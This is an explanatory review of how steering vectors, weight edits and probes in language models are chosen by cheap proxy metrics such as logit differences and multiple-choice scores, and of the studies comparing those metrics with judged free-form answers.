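# Choosing steering vectors, edits and probes by cheap metrics, and how well those metrics predict model behaviour

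## What is chosen, and what it is chosen by

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers usually change a model's behaviour by training it further or by putting instructions in its prompt. Researchers can also work with the network's internals by adding a vector to its intermediate calculations while it runs, rewriting a few of its stored numbers, or training a small classifier on the intermediate calculations to detect a behaviour. Each technique has settings to choose, such as the layer, the direction and the strength. Testing every setting properly means generating and grading many answers for each one, so researchers often choose by a quicker measurement and hope that it predicts what the model will write.

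### From tokens to text

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that appears in many of these experiments, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, vectors of 2,304 numbers, and 26 layers.

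Neither block overwrites its input. Each adds its output to what was already there, so the running vector at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. With h for the residual stream at one position and ℓ for the layer:

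h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + block_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

Steering is possible because later layers take the sum as their input. A vector that a researcher adds to the sum therefore reaches them just as an earlier layer's output would. A model's activations are the numbers it computes on a given text, while its weights are set during training and stay the same from text to text.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a final matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits z into probabilities, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j). The denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another, and the difference between two logits is the log of the ratio of their probabilities, z_A − z_B = log(p_A / p_B). A logit difference of 2 therefore means that token A is about 7.4 times as likely as token B, but it doesn't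 show how likely either token is. The model might give them 74% and 10%, or 0.74% and 0.1%, and in the second case it will nearly always write something else.

To write an answer, the model picks one token, appends it to the text and runs again. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, write the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x as a product over its L tokens:

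P(y | x) = ∏ π(y_(t+1) | x, y_1 … y_t), for t = 0 to L − 1

The probability of each token depends on the tokens before it. A small change near the start can therefore change the rest of the answer, and a steering vector acts again at each step. Many measurements that take little compute use the probability of only one token. Others use teacher forcing, in which the researcher supplies the correct earlier tokens, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes.

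### Vectors, features, probes and edits

An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's activations or weights that aims to change its behaviour. The commonest kind of steering vector is a difference in means. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built theirs from questions with two lettered options; one question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. They ran the model on each question twice, ending once with the letter that shows the behaviour and once with the opposite letter, and recorded the residual stream at the letter's position. The vector for a given layer is the average difference over N questions:

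v = (1/N) Σ (a_i⁺ − a_i⁻)

Here a_i⁺ is the activation for question i with the behaviour and a_i⁻ the activation without it. The two prompts in a pair differ by one letter, so most of what the question itself contributes cancels in the subtraction. To steer the model, the researcher then replaces the residual stream h at that layer with

h + αv

at every position after the prompt. The multiplier α is the strength. A positive α pushes towards the behaviour, a negative one pushes away from it, and zero leaves the model as it was.

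Im and Li proved that, if the same vector must be added to every h⁻, the difference in means brings them closest to their matching h⁺ in average squared distance. This is because the constant closest to a random quantity in average squared distance is its mean, and here the quantity is h⁺ − h⁻. But the theorem concerns activations, and it holds equally at every layer, so it doesn't help in choosing a layer. It also doesn't determine the strength, α. Im and Li tried six values between 0.5 and 3 and kept the one that did best on a validation set (data set aside for making such choices).

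The direction can come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of a difference in means. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as sparse combinations of many directions, called features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives the usual number of features as 16 to 128 times the length of the activation vector, so vectors of 2,000 numbers would yield 32,000 to 256,000 candidate directions at a single layer.

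A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. The standard linear version computes sigmoid(w · h), a number between 0 and 1, from the activation vector h. Training adjusts the weights w to make that number match the labels on training examples. Researchers measure a probe by its accuracy or by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. They use probes to monitor models and to choose which layer to intervene on, reasoning that a layer where a probe works well is a good candidate. Sometimes they also use w itself as the steering vector.

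An edit changes a model's weights. A typical edit alters a matrix in the feed-forward block of one or a few layers so that the model completes "The Space Needle is in" with a different city. The edit applies to every later prompt, whereas a researcher can switch a steering vector off. The main choice is which layer's weights to alter.

### The search and its cost

*Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) considers 22 layers and 5 strengths, or 110 candidates for one behaviour on one model. With 32 validation prompts per candidate, a full search needs 3,520 generated answers, and grading each answer for both behaviour and fluency takes 7,040 judgements. The steering benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses 500 concepts, 10 instructions and 14 strengths, or 70,000 answers for each steering method at each layer tested.

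One way to reduce computation is to generate fewer answers. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) searched two layers and whole-number strengths from 1 to 5, using five random questions for each combination. It chose the setting with the strongest trait expression among those with an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100, then searched around that setting in steps of 0.1. An average over five questions is imprecise. If scores for single answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, the average would have a standard error of about 13 points. The highest of many such averages also tends to overstate the true effect of its setting (the winner's curse).

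The other saving is to avoid generating answers for most candidates at all. A proxy metric is a cheap measurement that a researcher uses to choose an intervention in place of the behaviour that matters. These are the common ones:

| Proxy metric | What the researcher measures | What it usually helps to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Change in the gap between the scores of two candidate next tokens | Layer, direction or strength |
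| Probe accuracy | How well a classifier at one layer sorts labelled examples | Layer to steer, or probe to deploy |
| Feature activation | How strongly an SAE feature responds to text that contains the concept | Feature |
| Geometric separation | Distance between activations with and without the behaviour, relative to their spread | Layer, or whether to steer at all |
| Causal tracing | How far one restored internal state brings back a correct prediction after the researcher corrupts the input | Layer to edit |
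| Teacher-forced success | Probability of the desired answer when the model receives the correct earlier tokens | Edit |
| Effect on a single prompt | Change in the model's response to one input | Any of these |

Zhang and colleagues rate probing as weak evidence about causes, because a layer can hold information that the model never uses. They rate causal methods, such as causal tracing, as strong evidence but computationally demanding, because each component tested needs its own run of the model. They also note that researchers commonly use probe rankings only to shortlist components for later intervention tests. A proxy can be less accurate when it is used for shortlisting than when it makes the final choice, because a good candidate only has to rank near the top.

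### Scoring the behaviour that matters

The target behaviour is what the model does in freely generated answers to the test set, the prompts that were not used to build or choose the intervention. Wu and colleagues, for example, split their ten instructions per concept in half, picked the strength using one half and reported the score on the other.

Free text has no answer key, so most researchers give a second language model the question, the answer and a scoring rubric, and have it grade the answer. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 10 for how much of the behaviour they showed. Hundia and colleagues used the smaller GPT-4o-mini, with a scale from −5 to 5 for behaviours that have a real opposite, so that a neutral answer could be distinguished from the opposite behaviour. They kept a one-sided scale from 0 to 5 for sycophancy, because honesty is the absence of sycophancy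 rather than its opposite.

A model can score well on the target behaviour even when steering has broken its output. Hundia and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B towards corrigibility (willingness to accept correction from humans) and asked whether it would accept a change to its conversational style. At strength 2 the answer was cheerful and coherent, and the judge gave it +5. At strength 10 the model repeated nearly the same question over and over, and the judge still gave it +3. On a separate fluency scale from 0 to 2, the first answer scored 2 and the second scored 0. Hundia and colleagues therefore considered only combinations of layer and strength for which more than 28 of the 32 answers scored at least 1 for fluency.

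Wu and colleagues instead combine the checks into one score. Their judge gives 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean, 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or zero if any part is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 0 therefore gets 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 1.33. A fluency threshold and a combined score can pick different winners from the same candidates, because differences in fluency above the threshold don't affect which candidate is chosen.

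Fluency also has a narrow meaning in these rubrics. The coherence prompt reproduced in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) lets a completely incorrect answer score 100 if it is coherent. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for wider damage, including lost knowledge, weaker mathematics, social bias and susceptibility to jailbreaks. On the two Gemma models tested, any activation steering method that expressed the target concept more strongly than a prompting baseline also caused more side effects overall.

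Researchers have checked judges against people mostly on small samples. In *MetaSteer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and one human annotator scored the same 50 outputs, and their ratings had an intraclass correlation of about 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) reports correlations between judge and human ratings of 0.88 for factuality and 0.86 for fluency on 100 answers to multi-step questions. Agreement depends on the quality being judged. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports 99% agreement for sentiment and 97% for topic but 73% for fluency, with most disagreements in the middle of the five-point scale. These figures probably overstate agreement a little, because the annotators were shown a label and marked whether they agreed with it. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), the judge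 was too generous about instruction following. It gave full marks to 176 answers that people had rated as only weakly related to the instruction, many of which did little more than elaborate on the prompt's wording.

When a judge's scores are used to choose between candidates, the pattern of its errors matters more than their number. Random disagreement averages out over more answers, and uniform leniency doesn't change the candidates' ranking. An error that grows with intervention strength, such as giving credit for looping text, favours interventions that damage the model, and scoring more answers doesn't correct it.

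### Three senses of "predict"

A claim that a proxy predicts behaviour can mean that it estimates the size of an effect accurately, ranks candidates correctly, or selects a good candidate. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, who must choose among trained decision policies without running them all, measure these separately. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses absolute error for size, Spearman's rank correlation for ranking, and regret, the gap between the best candidate and the chosen one, for selection.

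Accuracy about size is the most demanding kind. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, the candidate with the highest estimate is at most 2ε worse than the true best, because the proxy can overrate the pick by at most ε and underrate the best by at most ε. Most proxies cannot be accurate in this sense because they are in different units from the behaviour. A probe's accuracy, for example, is not an amount of sycophancy. Such proxies may still be useful, since *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that scores used for selection need not match true performance if they correlate well with it.

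Spearman's correlation (ρ) measures how closely the proxy's ranking of candidates matches their true ranking. It is 1 when the two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. For n candidates without ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks.

For the pick, steering researchers often report recovery, the share of the best available improvement that the chosen candidate achieves:

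recovery = (chosen − baseline) / (best − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score without any intervention. Recovery is 1 minus the ratio of the regret to the best available improvement, which puts behaviours with different room for improvement on one scale. It becomes erratic when that improvement is small. With a baseline of 0.40 and a best candidate at 0.45, a choice that scores 0.38 has a recovery of −40%, although all three scores are close together.

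Four of the methods in *AxBench* show how much a metric's success at ranking methods can differ from its success at choosing one. The metric here is detection, which a researcher might use to choose a method for steering. Wu and colleagues measured how well each method's direction detects a concept in text (AUROC) and how well the same method steers (the harmonic-mean score, from 0 to 2). The four methods are the difference in means, the linear probe, an SAE feature chosen by its existing label, and an SAE feature chosen because its activation best separated the training examples.

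| Method | Detection, average of four sites | Steering, average of four sites | Detection, Gemma-2-9B layer 31 | Steering, Gemma-2-9B layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 0.921 | 0.158 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 0.942 | 0.099 |
| SAE feature picked by activation | 0.917 | 0.157 | 0.907 | 0.143 |
| SAE feature picked by label | 0.695 | 0.165 | 0.659 | 0.140 |

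Choosing by average detection score selects the difference in means, which is also the best of the four methods at steering on average, so recovery is 100%. But the detection ranking barely predicts the steering ranking (ρ = 0.2), and the linear probe is second at detection and last at steering. The sizes of the gaps in detection are no better as predictors. The widest gap, between the two SAE features, corresponds to almost no difference in steering, while the difference in means and the probe, the best and worst methods at steering, differ by only 0.002 in detection.

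A proxy that swapped only the top two steering methods would have ρ = 0.8, and it would have chosen worse. It would pick the SAE feature with the existing label, which scores 0.165, when the best method scores 0.239. That is a recovery of 69% if the unsteered model scores zero, which is a reasonable assumption because an answer that never mentions the concept scores zero. A good rank correlation can hide an error at the top of the ranking, which matters most when a researcher uses only the top-ranked method.

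The perfect pick on the averages was partly luck, because such a small lead is easily reversed. It is reversed at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, where the probe detects best but steers worst, ρ falls to −0.2, and recovery on the same assumption is 63%. One successful choice is weak evidence for a proxy, which needs to be tested over many behaviours and models. Even then, the median recovery can hide a few very bad picks.

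### Which behaviour, which layer, which answer

These measures also depend on what the researcher is comparing. A proxy may predict which behaviours respond to steering, which layer is best for a given behaviour, or whether the intervention worked on one answer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) therefore reports separate correlations across concepts and across layers. The outcome in both is the change in the probability of a single next token.

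Comparing a proxy's values between behaviours helps someone decide whether to steer at all, but may not help them choose a layer. A proxy could correctly predict that corrigibility is easy to steer and wealth-seeking is hard, yet have the same value at every layer. A proxy could also identify the best layer for every behaviour but be misleading when compared between behaviours, because its overall level varies for unrelated reasons, such as the wording of the examples. Depth can also make a proxy seem more useful for choosing layers than it is. If both the proxy and the steering effect rise towards the end of the network, they will correlate even when the proxy adds nothing to the rule "steer late".

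Predictions about individual answers can help decide, for example, which outputs to check or which prompts to steer. They are harder to make than predictions about layers because they can't use the averages that make a layer's score stable. Hundia and colleagues found that the separation of activations was a good guide to choosing layers for free-form text, at least for vectors averaged over whole answers. But they found that the position of a single answer's activation along the steering direction was an inconsistent guide to whether that answer showed the behaviour.

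## Multiple-choice scores and logit differences against free-form answers

A researcher can score a steering vector without grading any text. They give the model two-option questions, like those Panickssery and colleagues used to build their vectors, and compare its logits for the two answer letters with and without the vector. Each multiple-choice answer takes one run of the model, whereas a written answer of 100 tokens takes about 100 runs and must then be graded. Joschka Braun writes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) that researchers mostly evaluate steering in multiple-choice settings, and calls for measures that go beyond logit differences.

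### How the score works

For question i, let z_i⁺ be the logit of the letter whose option shows the behaviour and z_i⁻ the logit of the other letter. The logit difference is d_i = z_i⁺ − z_i⁻. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, turns it into a probability by ignoring every token except the two letters:

π_i = exp(z_i⁺) / (exp(z_i⁺) + exp(z_i⁻)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d_i))

The behaviour score B is the average of π_i over all questions, and the effect of steering is B with the vector minus B without it. Other researchers instead average the logit differences, average the desired letter's probability among all tokens, or count the questions on which the desired letter has the higher logit.

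These versions can give different results because a probability flattens out near 0 and 1. Raising d from 0 to 2 lifts π from 0.50 to 0.88, while raising it from 4 to 6 lifts π only from 0.982 to 0.998. An average of logit differences counts the two changes as equal. Average probabilities and counts of questions can also rank results differently. Im and Li steered a model towards coordinating with other AIs and, separately, towards self-awareness. The desired letter had a higher average probability for coordination (69% against 65%), but it was the most probable letter on fewer questions (74% against 80%).

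### From a letter to a written answer

To treat any of these scores as a measure of behaviour, a researcher has to assume that:

1. the change carries over to new questions in the same format;
2. the vector favours what an option means, whichever letter stands beside it;
3. a model that prefers an answer when the prompt offers it will write something similar when the prompt doesn't;
4. the effect lasts through a full answer, and the text stays coherent.

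When the aim is only to choose among candidates, a failed assumption does harm if it affects some candidates more than others.

### The first comparisons

Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to find the best layer for steering Llama 2 7B Chat. They added and subtracted each vector at every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13. They then had GPT-4 rate written answers, and the ratings moved in the intended direction for all seven behaviours.

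Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, found a case in which the same method failed. They doubled the layer-13 vector for corrigibility and asked the model whether it would authorise a change that made it speak more formally. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) told the model that it was not controllable. When the question listed two options, the model chose (A) and authorised the change. When they asked the same question without the options, it answered that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. The test used one question and one randomly sampled answer in each format, and the system prompt worked against the vector. It shows that the third assumption can fail, but not how often.

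Pres and colleagues also ran a larger test with 50 open-ended prompts. GPT-4 wrote one continuation that matched the behaviour and one that opposed it, and they measured how steering changed the rescaled log-likelihood of each. They looked most closely at the continuations on which the unsteered model was furthest from the desired preference. On these, the corrigibility vector lowered the opposing continuations by 0.04 and the corrigible ones by 0.01. The gap widened, which would count as success on a logit-difference metric, even though the corrigible text became less likely. The vector for myopia (preferring immediate rewards) lowered the opposing continuations by 0.05 and the myopic ones by 0.02. These measurements are closer to free-form generation but don't test it, because they are teacher-forced on text that another model wrote.

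A single written answer can also mislead. Pres and colleagues steered the model towards myopia and offered it a new car now or a better one in a year. It wrote that it would choose the "latter", so the steering appeared to have failed. But the model had given "latter" and "immediate" a probability of 39% each at that point in the answer, so another sample could easily have chosen the immediate car. Without steering, none of the ten most likely words at that point was myopic.

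Im and Li provide the main early evidence that multiple-choice results carry over to free-form answers. They compared four ways of building a vector for a 7B Llama chat model: the difference in means, the weights of a probe, and two methods based on principal components (the directions along which activations vary most). In multiple choice, the difference in means came first for all seven behaviours. For free text, they measured the gap between GPT-4's ratings when they added the vector and when they subtracted it. The difference in means had the largest gap for four behaviours and the second largest, behind the probe, for the other three.

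| Behaviour | Multiple choice: difference in means | Multiple choice: probe | Free text: difference in means | Free text: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 68.9% | 41.7% | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Corrigibility | 85.7% | 79.5% | 2.28 | 7.58 |
| One-boxing (a choice in Newcomb's problem, a decision puzzle) | 65.1% | 54.0% | 2.66 | 0.09 |
| Refusal | 87.5% | 79.2% | 0.40 | 0.00 |
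| Self-awareness | 64.9% | 40.3% | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Survival instinct | 61.7% | 43.1% | 0.89 | 1.46 |
| Wealth-seeking | 63.8% | 55.8% | 0.44 | 2.52 |

A researcher who chose the difference in means by its multiple-choice score would therefore never have done worse than second out of four in free text. It was sometimes far behind the probe, though, with a free-text gap that was 61% of the probe's for survival instinct, 30% for corrigibility and 17% for wealth-seeking. The probe also had the larger average gap across all seven behaviours, 1.65 points against 1.09, mostly because of corrigibility. For survival instinct, the probe was the best of the four methods in free text even though it had ranked last in multiple choice.

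The gaps also don't show how high the ratings were. For refusal, answers scored 10 when Im and Li added the difference in means and 9.6 when they subtracted it, while the two principal-component methods gave about 4.5 in both directions. The difference in means ranks above them because of its 0.4-point gap, even though the model refused almost completely either way. If 4.5 is close to the unsteered level, subtracting the difference in means made the model refuse more.

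Im and Li tuned the multiplier for each method in the multiple-choice test. For the free-text test, they rebuilt the vectors from written answers and fixed the multiplier at plus or minus 1. Their result therefore supports using multiple choice to choose a method, but it doesn't show that a particular vector's multiple-choice score predicts how that vector will affect free text.

### New questions in the same format

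Raj tested particular vectors on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, myopia and coordination with other AIs. For each behaviour, Raj divided the questions into one set for building vectors, one for choosing among them and one for the final test. Sycophancy had 900, 300 and 300 questions in these sets, and corrigibility had the fewest, with 204, 68 and 68.

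Raj chose the layer first, then the strength. To choose the layer, Raj scanned every layer, then tried nine strengths from −2 to 2 at each of nine neighbouring layers, and picked the layer with the largest total gain on the validation questions. The total was the best gain towards the behaviour plus the best gain away from it. Raj then picked the strength with the largest gain that kept losses on three benchmarks within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The benchmarks were MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (common sense). If no strength both helped and stayed within the limit, Raj set the strength to zero, which leaves the model unsteered. Raj then froze every setting and measured it on new questions, without choosing again for settings that failed.

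Gains in behaviour scores on the validation questions closely matched those on the test questions. Across 109 different nonzero settings, the two had a Spearman correlation of 0.945, and the average gain was 0.125 on validation and 0.124 on test. This strongly supports the first assumption, but both sets use the same kind of question, so the correlation is not evidence about written answers. It also pools models, behaviours and directions, so it could be high even if the score were poor at ranking layers for any one behaviour.

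Raj also checked that the gains didn't come from disturbing the model in a general way. At each of the 109 settings, Raj tried 20 vectors of each of three kinds:

- random vectors of the same length as the real one;
- vectors built from the same examples after randomly swapping which member of each pair counted as positive;
- random vectors with their strength adjusted to cause the same disruption on prompts about other behaviours, measured by how far the next-token probabilities shifted.

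All three kinds of control vector had average gains close to zero, compared with 0.124 for the real vectors. The swapped-label vectors were the hardest to beat at individual settings. The real vector exceeded their 97.5th percentile at 72.5% of settings overall, but at only 53% for Llama 3.1. The learned direction therefore matters, but every control used multiple-choice scoring, which can't show whether a vector works only when the prompt lists the options.

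On new questions, the limits on capability loss held less often than the behaviour changes did. With the 1-point budget, Raj's procedure selected a nonzero strength in 24 of 56 cases. Of those 24, 23 still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 stayed within the budget on all three benchmarks, and 37.5% passed both tests. With the 3-point budget, 40 of 55 passed both (72.7%), and with the 5-point budget, 43 of 56 did (76.8%).

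The poor result at the 1-point budget is partly statistical, as Raj acknowledges. A setting passed only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy was within the budget. If steering flips 5% of 1,500 answers between right and wrong with no net loss, the interval still extends about 1.1 points below zero, so a harmless vector fails the 1-point budget.

Settings chosen under the 3-point budget also caused losses on tasks outside the three benchmarks. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10.2 points, though each test used only 64 problems and the fall was statistically clear for 14 of 56 settings. All three protected benchmarks are multiple-choice, while GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution. The fall is consistent with multiple-choice scores missing damage that appears in longer text, but mathematical ability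 may also be easier to damage.

### The same vectors in free text

Raj then applied the frozen settings from the 3-point budget and had the models write answers for three of the behaviours, with 24 prompts each. Raj had GPT-5.6 Sol rate the answers from 0 to 4 without telling it which model had written each one or how that model was steered. The table gives the average ratings across the four models.

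| Behaviour | Steered away from it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Sycophancy changed as the multiple-choice scores predicted. Steering away from refusal reduced it, but steering towards it didn't increase it. Hallucination rose whether Raj added or subtracted the vector, so using it to reduce invented facts would have slightly increased them.

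The hallucination vectors lost their ordered effect in free text, but unfamiliar questions don't seem to be the reason. Raj applied the same frozen vectors to 150 two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a separate dataset about common misconceptions, and they moved the score in the intended direction in seven of eight combinations of model and sign.

The free-text figures are rough because they come from only 24 prompts. If the average change per prompt had a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error would be 0.2, about the size of the 0.22 rise in hallucination. The results are good evidence that the hallucination vectors had no reliable two-way effect, but weak evidence that both signs increase hallucination. They also depend on one judge, whose ratings Raj didn't check against human ratings.

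Before judging, Raj removed 12 of 288 matched sets of three answers because at least one answer in each was still running after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, with 7 from the 24 prompts used to test steering away from refusal and 5 from the 24 used to test steering towards hallucination. Removing whole sets kept the comparisons matched but took some of the worst output out of the averages. The multiple-choice score didn't reveal this problem because it uses only the model's next token.

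Raj generated free text only at the settings that scored best on multiple choice. The experiment shows how those settings behave in free text, but not whether a different layer would have done better, which recovery would measure.

### When the effect follows the letter

Raj gives credit for whichever letter carries the behaviour on each question. If the behaviour appears under both letters about equally often, a vector that only favours "A" gains on some questions and loses on others. But if the behaviour always appears under the same letter, a vector can score well by favouring that letter alone. Letters are likely to matter, because Panickssery and colleagues noticed that activations at the answer position always separate by letter, whether or not they also separate by behaviour.

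Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested whether steering vectors act on answer letters or on the meanings they stand for. They used situations from the NormBank dataset, each labelled taboo, normal or expected. Two situations can differ in a single detail. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. The prompt described a situation and listed "A. taboo, B. normal, C. expected". They built vectors from the activations just before the answer, such as the average for expected situations minus the average for taboo ones. They then kept the vectors fixed and changed which letter stood for which label.

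In one of their tests, A meant expected, B meant taboo and C meant normal. For the vector from taboo to expected, the two explanations then predict different changes:

| Letter | Meaning when they built the vector | Meaning in the test | Change if steering follows the meaning | Change if steering follows the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | taboo | expected | up | down |
| B | normal | taboo | down | little |
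| C | expected | normal | little | up |

If steering acts on the meaning, A should become more likely relative to B, and if it acts on the letter, C should become more likely relative to A. Gao and colleagues measured both changes in log-likelihood, averaged them over four models and three vectors (taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected), and subtracted the effect of random vectors. The old target letter gained 3.00 relative to the old source letter, which multiplies its odds by about 20. The letter with the target meaning lost 0.33 relative to the letter with the source meaning, which multiplies its odds by 0.72.

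With the original letters, both measurements are 4.63, so a researcher who tested only that arrangement would have seen a large effect but could not have known that it came mostly from the letters. Meaning contributed somewhat, because a vector that raised one letter, lowered another by the same amount and left the third alone would have produced a meaning effect of about −1.5 in this test, well below the measured −0.33. In the other four rearrangements, the letter effect ranged from 3.07 to 4.13 and the meaning effect from −0.97 to 2.18, and the letter effect was larger in all four.

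Each letter usually keeps the same position on the page, so Gao and colleagues also reordered the rows and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. The effect followed the symbol's place in its sequence (third for C, Z and 3) more than the row it appeared in. It was much weaker with the new symbols, falling for Mistral from about 4.7 with the original letters to 1.0 with X, Y and Z and 0.3 with numbers. Qwen was an exception in this larger test, because its effect followed the answer's meaning more than its letter.

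To find which part of the steering vector affected the letters, Gao and colleagues calculated the gradient of the difference between two letters' logits. This gradient is the direction in the residual stream that raises one letter's logit fastest relative to the other's. Between 4 and 16 directions, depending on the model, captured over 90% of these gradients. Gao and colleagues then split each steering vector into the part along these directions and the remainder. The part along these directions had only 15.4% of the vector's squared length, but on its own it produced 96.3% of the effect on the old letters. The remainder produced 1.0%.

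They also built a vector from the gradients alone, and it moved the old letters almost twice as far as the original vector of the same length. Searching directly for the vector with the largest logit difference could therefore produce one that mainly changes letters.

The confound can also affect the choice of layer. Gao and colleagues repeated the test at four depths, using vectors of equal length, and measured each effect as the change in the gap between two options' probabilities. The last column is the letter effect minus the meaning effect, so it is negative where the meaning effect was larger.

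| Depth in the network | Effect with the original letters | Effect on the old letters after reassignment | Lead of letter over meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.238 | 0.065 | −0.061 |
| 62.5% | 0.241 | 0.130 | 0.098 |
| 75% | 0.305 | 0.215 | 0.236 |
| 87.5% | 0.171 | 0.160 | 0.208 |

A researcher who chose by the ordinary score, which uses the original letters, would pick the layer at 75% depth, where steering most strongly followed the letter over the meaning. The layer at half depth scored lower, but it was the only one of the four where steering followed the meaning more than the letter.

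To reduce letter effects, Gao and colleagues built a vector under each of the six ways of assigning the letters and averaged them. With the original letters, the averaged vector scored 1.26 and the ordinary one 4.62. The order was again reversed when the model had to complete the answer with the label itself ("expected" instead of "C"), where the averaged vector scored 3.91 and the ordinary one 2.85. Anyone choosing by the usual score would therefore have rejected the vector that did more to change which label the model gave. Averaging made meaning dominant in Llama and Gemma and strengthened its lead in Qwen, but the letter still slightly outweighed meaning in Mistral.

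Steering doesn't always follow the answer letter. In Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions that people have labelled bad, ok or good, it followed the meaning under all five rearrangements when averaged over the four models. The task may explain this, but so may the layer. Gao and colleagues steered Llama, Mistral and Gemma at middle layers on this dataset but at about 75% depth on NormBank, and their depth test had found that steering follows the meaning more at half depth. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the average effect followed the letter under every rearrangement, though steering in Qwen again followed the meaning. The letter effect therefore needs to be tested for each model and task, and can't be subtracted as a constant.

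A second confound is the answer the model already prefers. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a vector by subtracting activations for wrong answers from activations for correct ones, and applied it to a small Gemma model on questions about social bias and safety. Steering gave more help to whichever answer the model initially preferred, correct or wrong. If a model already gets most of the questions right, such a vector can raise the average correctness score by strengthening existing preferences. Im and Li found nearly the opposite with the difference in means. On questions where the unsteered model already favoured the desired answer, steering towards corrigibility lowered that answer's probability by 44 points. In both cases, the average can hide large differences between prompts.

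### Published vectors in 918 written answers

Gao and colleagues also tested the hallucination, refusal and sycophancy vectors that Panickssery and colleagues had published for Llama 2 7B and 13B. They generated 918 answers to the published open-ended prompts and scored each one by the median of three ratings from 0 to 10, given by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. To check these scores, two people rated 180 of the answers without knowing how each had been produced, and a third settled the large disagreements. The final human scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the medians from the three models.

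| Behaviour and model | Change in multiple-choice log-likelihood margin | Change in rating of written answers | 95% interval for written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, 13B | 3.81 | 2.72 | 1.66 to 3.82 |
| Hallucination, 7B | 2.82 | 0.29 | −0.65 to 1.24 |
| Refusal, 13B | 3.76 | 0.10 | −0.16 to 0.44 |
| Refusal, 7B | 2.80 | −0.36 | −0.96 to 0.04 |
| Sycophancy, 13B | −0.66 | 0.49 | −0.04 to 1.13 |
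| Sycophancy, 7B | −0.29 | 1.74 | 1.00 to 2.55 |

The rankings in the two columns of changes are almost unrelated, with a Spearman correlation of 0.09. Six cases are too few for a firm estimate, and the steering multiplier was 1 in multiple choice and 2 in free text. But this difference in strength can't easily explain why refusal had large multiple-choice effects and no clear increase in written answers, while sycophancy had the reverse. The table compares behaviours and models rather than layers, so multiple choice could still find the best layer for one behaviour.

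The option letters can't explain the refusal result either. When Gao and colleagues swapped A and B, the published hallucination and refusal vectors kept between 94% and 110% of their effect. The second assumption held for these vectors, at least when the options changed places, and the problem came from removing the options. The refusal answers may also have already been at one end of the rating scale, with no room to move further. That could explain why the GPT-5.1 judge recorded an average change of exactly zero for refusal, with a confidence interval of zero width.

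The results for sycophancy and refusal agree with other experiments. In Llama 2 13B, Panickssery and colleagues found that the multiple-choice score for sycophancy dropped from 0.63 to 0.60 when they added the vector and to 0.56 when they subtracted it. A search by multiple choice could therefore have discarded the vector, although it worked in written answers. Raj, and separately Gao and colleagues, failed to increase refusal in free text with vectors that scored well in multiple choice. The results for hallucination are less settled. In free text, the vector clearly worked for Llama 2 13B but had an uncertain effect for 7B, and Raj's average over four other vectors showed no ordered effect.

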